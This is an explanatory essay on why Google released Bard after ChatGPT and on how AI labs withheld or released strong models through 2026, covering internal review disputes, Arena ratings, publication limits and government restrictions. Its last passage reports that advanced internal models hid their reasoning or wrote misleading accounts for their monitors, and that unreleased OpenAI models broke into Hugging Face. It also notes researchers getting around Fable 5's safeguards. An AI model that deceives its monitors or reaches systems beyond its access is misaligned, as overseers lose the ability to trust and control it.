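Google released its models to developers at about the same time. It had listed MakerSuite, a tool for building AI prototypes in a web browser, in its slides that winter, and released it with the PaLM API in March. The slides also included image-generation technology for business customers, and the first of these customers got Imagen in May. That month Google also announced PaLM 2 and replaced LaMDA with it in Bard.

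Google moved much more slowly in Search. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reported that in October 2023 Google's search engine with generated answers was still a limited trial in the United States, India and Japan. People had to opt in, and Google warned them about the trial's limitations. Bard had been available in most of the world since May. Google took more risks with Bard, a new product labelled an experiment, than with Search, which it had spent 25 years persuading people to trust. This is what one would expect if fear for its reputation had been a large part of its earlier caution.

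### Objections inside Google

The most detailed account of Bard's approval is a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal ran as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The reporters spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents.

Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for the public. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told the group responsible for its AI Principles that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. A product would still need 100% on child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Employees said that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

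Shortly before the March launch, Google asked staff to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving advice would probably kill or seriously injure somebody. In February, an employee had already posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself and got simple facts wrong.

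In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter. She said that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided on a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles, though Google had laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team in January.

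Staff complaints don't show how often Bard went wrong, because people post the worst answers they get, and testers had no reason to tell 7,000 colleagues about good ones. Some employees thought Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors. One told The Washington Post that a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard was "reasonably clear and relatively robust", according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Others had never trusted the scores much, and thought Google would do more good by disclosing its training data or letting outside experts examine the model.

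The December meeting is better evidence than the complaints because it concerned the standard for release rather than the product. If Bloomberg's sources are right, within about a month of ChatGPT's release Google was considering lowering the score a model needed to pass on bias, while keeping the one for child safety. An improvement in LaMDA would not easily explain that.

### How a rival's release can reverse the choice

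Before ChatGPT, Google had to guess whether the public wanted a general chatbot. ChatGPT showed that tens of millions of people did, including for tasks where an invented fact does little damage. Fortune (2023) reported that when Jack Krawczyk, Google's product lead for Bard, briefed reporters before the May 2023 conference, his example was using Bard to help write invitations to his son's birthday party.

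ChatGPT's errors had made chatbot mistakes less scandalous, and Google could point to other companies' disclaimers and add its own.

Meanwhile, keeping LaMDA private no longer protected Search. Google earned over 80% of its revenue from digital advertising, and Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing startup, told Grant and Metz that people given a perfect answer to every query "won't click on any ads". Google would lose ad revenue by releasing a good chatbot, but after ChatGPT it might lose that revenue even without releasing one. Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. In internal slides from May 2023 that the Justice Department has published, Google (2023) warned that AI was "allowing other providers to reach users rapidly", and proposed placing its search engine inside other companies' apps, including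 chatbots.

The danger to Search seems to have been smaller than it looked. In a September 2025 ruling, the judge in the government's antitrust case against Google noted that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, according to MLex, and that Google's AI-generated summaries had increased the number of searches in the United States by 1.5% to 2%. Executives could not have known this in December 2022 and had to act on what they feared.

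Google also lost researchers by waiting. The Post reported that many of its top AI researchers had left for startups in the year before May 2023, some because they were frustrated that Google would not do seemingly obvious things such as putting a chatbot into Search. De Freitas and Shazeer had left for similar reasons in 2021. ChatGPT probably made the problem worse, because the remaining researchers could now see what a company could do with their ideas, and investors were eager to fund more chatbots.

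A hypothetical company illustrates how these changes combine. It has a finished chatbot and can release it or wait. It scores every consequence in points, with losses as negatives.

| | Before the rival's release | After the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from users | 10 | 14 |
| Harm to reputation from errors | −15 | −9 |
| Lost search advertising | −5 | −5 |
| **Total if the company releases** | **−10** | **0** |
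| **Total if the company waits** | **0** | **−8** |

Before the rival's release, waiting is better than releasing by ten points. Afterwards, releasing is better by eight, although the chatbot's answers haven't changed. The company would have been better off if the rival had released nothing. The company releases its chatbot because waiting no longer gives it a score of zero.

No single change would have made releasing the better choice. With only the higher demand, releasing would score −6 and waiting 0. With only the lower harm from errors, releasing would score −4 and waiting 0. With only the loss of customers to the rival, releasing would score −10 and waiting −8. On these numbers, the company needs at least two of the changes before it clearly prefers to release, which is one reason the participants can honestly disagree about what led to the release.

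Real executives had no such table, and Google had more options than releasing or waiting. It could release a smaller model, call it an experiment, limit it to two countries and keep it out of Search. Each of those steps reduces the harm from errors, and Google took all of them in March 2023. It could have done the same in 2021 but had no reason to make the effort.

### Better training, or plans already made?

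Better training could also explain the release under the scoring in the same table. If it had reduced the harm caused by errors from 15 points to 4, releasing would have scored 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, and the company would have released its chatbot even without a rival.

RLHF is the obvious candidate for such an improvement, and Pichai has cited its absence to explain why LaMDA was not ready in 2022. The method had matured by the end of that year, and ChatGPT demonstrated it publicly. Google probably improved Bard over the winter it spent working on it.

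Still, the people who reviewed Bard in March thought it was not ready, and the leaders who approved it were counting on further training and stronger safeguards. In January, Google had compared its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content with OpenAI's, using figures OpenAI had published, and OpenAI's did better in every category. If the code red led Google to train LaMDA harder that winter, then the better training was itself a result of ChatGPT's release, not a separate explanation for Google's decision.

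The second alternative is that Google was about to release its models anyway. AI Test Kitchen and the internal search demonstrations support this, and the slides contain stronger evidence. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that includes Dean, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out and reviewed products meant for the May conference. These included an app called Image Generation Studio, a third version of AI Test Kitchen, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and a tool for summarising videos. That is too much to design in two weeks, so some of it must have been under way before ChatGPT.

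But most of these are narrow tools, and the products the Times named did not include a general chatbot that anyone could use. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could have trouble getting access to its most advanced models, and often tried ideas on other companies' models first. A company close to a wide release would probably have given its engineers access. Google does seem to have been planning more AI products for 2023, but the evidence that these included a public LaMDA is Pichai's later recollection.

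In the autumn 2023 antitrust trial over Google's search engine, the Justice Department argued that Google had been well ahead in generative AI but had held it back for fear of losing its search monopoly. The department cited as evidence how quickly Google released its tools once Microsoft acted. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, testified that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users, because of concerns about factuality and toxicity, and had been developing it gradually out of public view.

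Each side had an interest in its version. Alba and Nylen explain that the government needed to show harm to consumers, and a delayed invention would count as harm. Google wanted to look careful and not especially dominant, although Pichai was telling investors in the same month how excited and confident the company was about AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who had left Google in 2022, expressed the government's view before the trial. He told the Post that Google had been unwilling "to undermine their existing revenue streams", not cautious, and that such companies act only when they face a real external threat. He said this in the week his own company launched a chatbot, and more bluntly than in his later account, which gave search as one of several objections.

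In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google over the deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, but he found little evidence that it had withheld new technology. He also found that Google had not needed competition to make it innovate, with the one notable exception of Bard, which he called a clear example of the company responding to a competitor. He treated Bard as a direct response to Microsoft's announcement of the new Bing, though Google had announced Bard a day earlier. Google most likely knew about Microsoft's plans and brought its own announcement forward. The ruling supports the view that competition hastened Bard, but it doesn't establish that Google had previously suppressed a chatbot to protect its advertising.

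Documents that Google has and the public does not could settle most of this.

| Explanation | What would support it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| A rival changed the costs and benefits | Lower pass marks after 30 November 2022 for a model that had changed little | Employees describe a lower mark for fairness; how much the model changed is unknown |
| Training had improved | Much better scores for the Bard of March 2023 than for the LaMDA of mid-2022 on the same safety test | No published comparison |
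| Google was about to release anyway | A plan from before 30 November 2022 with a launch date for a general chatbot | Restricted demos, internal search trials and Pichai's recollection |

The timing of Claude's release in March 2023 doesn't show whether better training or pressure from ChatGPT was the main reason Google released its models. If it was better training, developers with no search engine to defend should also have released chatbots once the method worked. Anthropic was one such developer, but it too was reacting to ChatGPT.

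On current evidence, the change in Google's incentives explains the releases better than the alternatives do. It accounts for the lower standards, the reassigned staff and the announcement one day before Microsoft's, which better training alone would not explain. Google's existing plans probably explain why it had so much to show by May.

### How did the released models compare?

Once Google had released its models, outsiders could compare them with OpenAI's. In May 2023 LMSYS, a group with members from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, launched Chatbot Arena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor to the website types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMSYS turns the votes into ratings.

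At first it used Elo ratings, with the same formula for the expected result that Anthropic's researchers had applied to their assistants. After each vote, the ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. K sets how far a single vote can move a rating. If K is 4 and a model that is expected to win 64% of the time does win, its rating rises by 4 × (1 − 0.64), or 1.44 points. If it loses, its rating falls by 4 × 0.64, or 2.56 points, because the result was more surprising. Over thousands of votes, the ratings settle near values that predict the results.

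With this method, the order of the votes slightly affects the ratings. The Arena later moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies this model to 1.8 million Arena votes and argues that people have become harder to please. Ratings are therefore most useful for comparing models at the same date.

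These were the ratings on LMSYS's leaderboard in late May 2023, about two weeks after Google announced PaLM 2. The last column gives each model's expected score against PaLM 2, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Developer | Arena rating | Expected score against PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1,225 | 74% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 1,195 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1,143 | 64% |
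| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | University researchers | 1,054 | 52% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 1,042 | |

PaLM 2 performed worse than both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. It performed about as well as Vicuna, a small model that researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Facebook had beaten Meena in much the same way.

PaLM 2 did better on exams than in the Arena, scoring about halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MMLU. The results differed partly because Google reported exam scores for the largest PaLM 2, while the Arena tested Bison, the smaller version available to developers. Bison also refused questions more readily than its competitors and was weak in languages other than English. Arena visitors mostly want a helpful reply, so even a model with extensive medical knowledge can lose their votes by refusing to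 answer.

LMSYS checked its results with a second test, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to questions and their follow-ups. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports scores of 8.99 out of 10 for GPT-4 and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score may be biased because it graded its own answers, but win rates from AI judges closely matched those from people on both MT-Bench and the Arena. People preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often on the follow-up questions than on the first ones, which suggests that some of their advantage appeared only after a conversation had started.

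The Arena cannot show whether Google's private lead was real, because Google never let anyone enter the 2022 versions of LaMDA or PaLM. But if Google had been far ahead in chatbots in November 2022, it would have had to lose that lead in six months, even with its founders back at the company and whole departments working on little else. It is simpler to suppose that it never had such a lead over OpenAI. PaLM was strong on exam questions, but Google had not turned that strength into a better assistant.

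A larger PaLM 2 with fewer refusals would surely have rated higher, so size and caution explain part of the gap. But that doesn't support the claim that Google had been holding back a finished product better than ChatGPT, because much of the work of finishing a model is making it cheap enough to run for millions of people and teaching it when to refuse.

### Fewer papers

As Google released its models, it began to restrict the publication of its research. In February 2023 Dean told the research division that it would now share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, two people who were at the meeting told the Post. His reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Until then he had run the division rather like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 papers since 2019.

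For people working on language models, the rules had already tightened in December with the code red. A former researcher said that getting a paper approved could take repeated, intense reviews by senior staff. Employees on the meeting's live stream nevertheless welcomed Dean's announcement with cheerful emoji. One of them told the Post that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game."

Others were less happy with the new limits on publishing. Many scientists had joined Google on the understanding that they could publish, and some left over the change. Google had already been losing researchers because it would not release products. The field moved fast, so researchers waiting for approval also risked someone else publishing the same discovery first. Some feared that Google would use the reviews to block papers it disliked, such as the one over which Timnit Gebru had lost her job.

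Google continued to restrict the publication of its research after the emergency ChatGPT caused. Google DeepMind, formed in April 2023 from the company's two main AI laboratories, later put a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which cites the Financial Times.

Google withheld PaLM in 2022 but published its size and much about its training. When it sold access to PaLM 2 in 2023, it no longer disclosed the model's size or the details of its design. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4. Competitors and academics studying why models behaved as they did could learn less from Google than before.

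Outsiders could now measure how the products behaved, though. Percy Liang's group at Stanford had been unable to test PaLM in 2022. The next year, Liang and other researchers examined public AI search tools, including the new Bing, and found that only about 70% of Bing's citations were correct, the Post reported.

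## Does competition always push the strongest models into public use?

Competition does not always push the strongest models into public use. From 2023 to 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually released a leading model on the day they announced it, but they also kept some strong systems private for months while competitors were releasing theirs. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far stronger than anything they sold. ChatGPT had made it less embarrassing for Google to release a chatbot that made mistakes, but a competitor's release does much less to remove other obstacles, such as a model's ability to break into other people's computers, a shortage of chips or a government order.

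### Releases in the same week

GPT-4 and Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, and releases this close together became common. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o. On 5 August that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released two open-weight models, followed by GPT-5 two days later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Except for the image generator, all of these were available to at least some customers on the day they were announced, whereas Google had taken 22 months to go from announcing LaMDA to letting customers use it.

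Shared release dates are weaker evidence of competition than they look. Suppose three companies each release eight models a year, on working days picked at random. There are 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 ways to pair one company's release with another's, and each pair has about a 1-in-250 chance of falling on the same day, so about 0.8 same-day pairs a year would happen by chance. The short release lags are better evidence, but they leave out any time a company kept a finished model secret, such as the seven months for GPT-4.

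### Strong models that stayed private

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as a single model for text, sound and pictures. It made the model available for text that day but did not release its image generation for more than ten months. OpenAI said at the start that it still had to work on infrastructure, usability and safety. Google opened a similar feature to developers about two weeks before OpenAI released its own, so competition may have determined the release date. But many other image generators were available during the previous ten months, and that competition had not led OpenAI to release the feature. Two days after the release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's chips were "melting" under the demand, and the company limited how many pictures people could make.

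On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Altman said the company did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for many months. Google announced its own gold-medal result two days later and in August gave subscribers a faster, weaker version of its model. Despite Google's result, OpenAI kept to its plan and released GPT-5 that month without the olympiad model's abilities.

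Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest exception. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a technical report, that staff had begun using an early version on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and Google among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

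Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but withheld the model because of what it had seen in the cybersecurity tests. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and thought it was reasonable to accept the delay to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic released a public version fairly soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the filter would also catch some legitimate work. By the company's own figures, Fable 5 beat the competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark, so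 no competitor had overtaken Anthropic when it released the model. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and it released Fable 5 when it thought it had them.

In autumn 2026 the public saw results from some withheld models but could not use the models themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, made with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, and The Record reported that an internal Claude model had found them.

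Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. Outsiders never got evidence of this kind for LaMDA. But mathematicians still can't tell from a proof how often the model fails, because a company can publish only its best results.

| Model | Announced | Public release | Reason given for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's image generation | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | Infrastructure, usability and safety |
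| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | Not part of GPT-5 in August 2025 | Experimental research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | As Fable 5, a successor with filters, 9 June 2026 | Ability to attack software |
| The Claude behind the Riemann proof | November 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | None for this model; employees cite safety in general |

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and a company benefits when people hear that its secret models are astonishing. But several sources also accused their executives of losing touch with the danger and said they feared profit would take priority, which would do little to promote a company.

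### The government steps in

Until June 2026, developers made these decisions themselves. That changed after Mythos Preview alarmed officials. President Trump first postponed an order on advanced AI because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A few weeks later he issued a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls longer than a product cycle. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

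On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get US approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology, not the use of a model. The ban covered even foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* dates the shutdown to that evening, while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it to the next day.

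Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and that cyber defenders routinely did the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

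On 26 June Anthropic said the government would let it bring back Mythos 5 for a restricted group. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic four days later, and the models returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". In October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered.

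Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5, but its customers could not use it for over two weeks. No release by OpenAI could have changed that, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. Competition did affect the government, since Trump had hesitated because of China, and Stratfor warned that the new policy could give Chinese companies a victory. But a government responds to such pressure over months, and it can decide that security matters more.

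### Which reasons does a rival's release remove?

| Reason for withholding a model | Does a rival's release weaken it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of embarrassing mistakes | Yes, people get used to them | LaMDA |
| Doubt that anyone wants the product | Yes, the rival's users show that they do | LaMDA |
| Dangerous abilities | Only if the rival's model has them too | Mythos Preview |
| Too few chips | No | GPT-4o's image generation, in part |
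| Government restriction | No, or only slowly | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |
| Greater value in internal use | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra |

The hypothetical company gained by releasing its chatbot once a rival had released one, because releasing scored 0 points and waiting scored −8. If its model could also help criminals attack hospitals, and the company put the expected harm at 20 points, releasing would score −20. The company would then wait, because waiting would still score −8 and the rival's ordinary chatbot would not reduce the expected harm.

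Withholding a model that can hack prevents less harm if a rival's model has the same ability, because criminals could use that one. Anthropic made this argument in June, when it said that other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but every company can use it once one of them has been careless, so the most cautious developer delays a dangerous ability only until the least cautious one releases it.

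A chip being used to serve customers is unavailable for training or research, and a competitor's launch does not increase the supply of chips. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. A shortage of computing power could therefore have been another reason for Anthropic to start with a few dozen partners, though the company did not say so.

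Internal use hardly mattered in 2022, when LaMDA could not do Google's research, but it mattered a great deal by 2026. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". His team had become so productive with it that it moved some plans up by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

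A company in that position has a reason to keep its best model private even if the model is harmless and customers are asking for it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, presumably because it needed the revenue. A head start is also worth less once competitors have something similar. So far, the incentive to withhold models seems to have delayed releases without stopping them.

### How far ahead were the internal models?

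The best measurements come from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined internal test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

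METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The researchers also did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. But the published part includes a chart of Anthropic's public and internal models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it.

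In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the daily gap between the best model Anthropic's staff had and the best one its customers could use, from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, estimated in September 2026 that scores had recently been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, 5 points take a little over four months. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast, 5 points would take about two months. The two indexes use different tests, so this conversion is rough. It also compares Anthropic's models only with each other. Customers could have bought a model from OpenAI or Google, so the true gap between the strongest private model and the best public one may have been smaller or larger.

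GPT-4 stayed private for seven months, about twice the three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. But the field moved more slowly then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. At about half the recent rate of 14 points a year, seven months of ordinary progress in 2022 and 2023 would have added about 4 points. OpenAI's lead over its customers was therefore longer in months than Anthropic's average lead in 2026, but about the same in ability. If GPT-4 was a bigger step than seven months of ordinary progress, as its exam scores suggest, OpenAI's lead was also larger in ability.

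Individual tests give a different impression. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* repeats Anthropic's figures for the model and for Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could use. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, so the private model failed on about two-thirds fewer problems. On the 2026 US mathematics olympiad, they scored 97.6% and 42.3%. GPT-4 made 55% fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 on MMLU and 36% fewer on short Python programs. Measured crudely by the reduction in mistakes, Mythos Preview was at least as far ahead of Opus 4.6 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3.5.

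Observers also disagree about how unusual the jump to Mythos Preview was. Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, took it as a possible sign that progress was speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put it at about six months of normal progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but noted that outsiders' estimates placed the model close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. His best guess was that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to tasks a model carries out by itself. Mythos Preview was especially good at those, which are also the abilities most useful to a company's own researchers.

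### Will the gap widen?

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects competition to always push the strongest models into public use. But to release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for jobs its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. This takes effort away from building the next model. Releases may also bring political trouble if each one puts more people out of work. A company that expects to earn enormous sums by reaching superintelligence first has less interest in what it could earn from today's customers. As progress speeds up, the same delay in months becomes a larger gap in ability.

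He would therefore bar a company from using an existing model to help build a new one until the public has had access to the existing model for at least 90 days. Dario Amodei had already proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but without the public release. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Both argue that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help design its successor.

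How much protection comes from withholding a model from the public depends on the danger. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders might use it to attack software. Its own engineers presumably had no such plans, so a model that reliably obeys its users could be reckless to release but fairly safe to use inside the company. Keeping a model inside offers far less protection if it deceives its users or ignores their instructions, because it can reach the company's computers and influence the training of later models. Anthropic took that risk seriously enough to hold a 24-hour review before most of its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, its first such review for any model.

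The employees who talked to Mills worried about both dangers. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI had already found this out when some of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.
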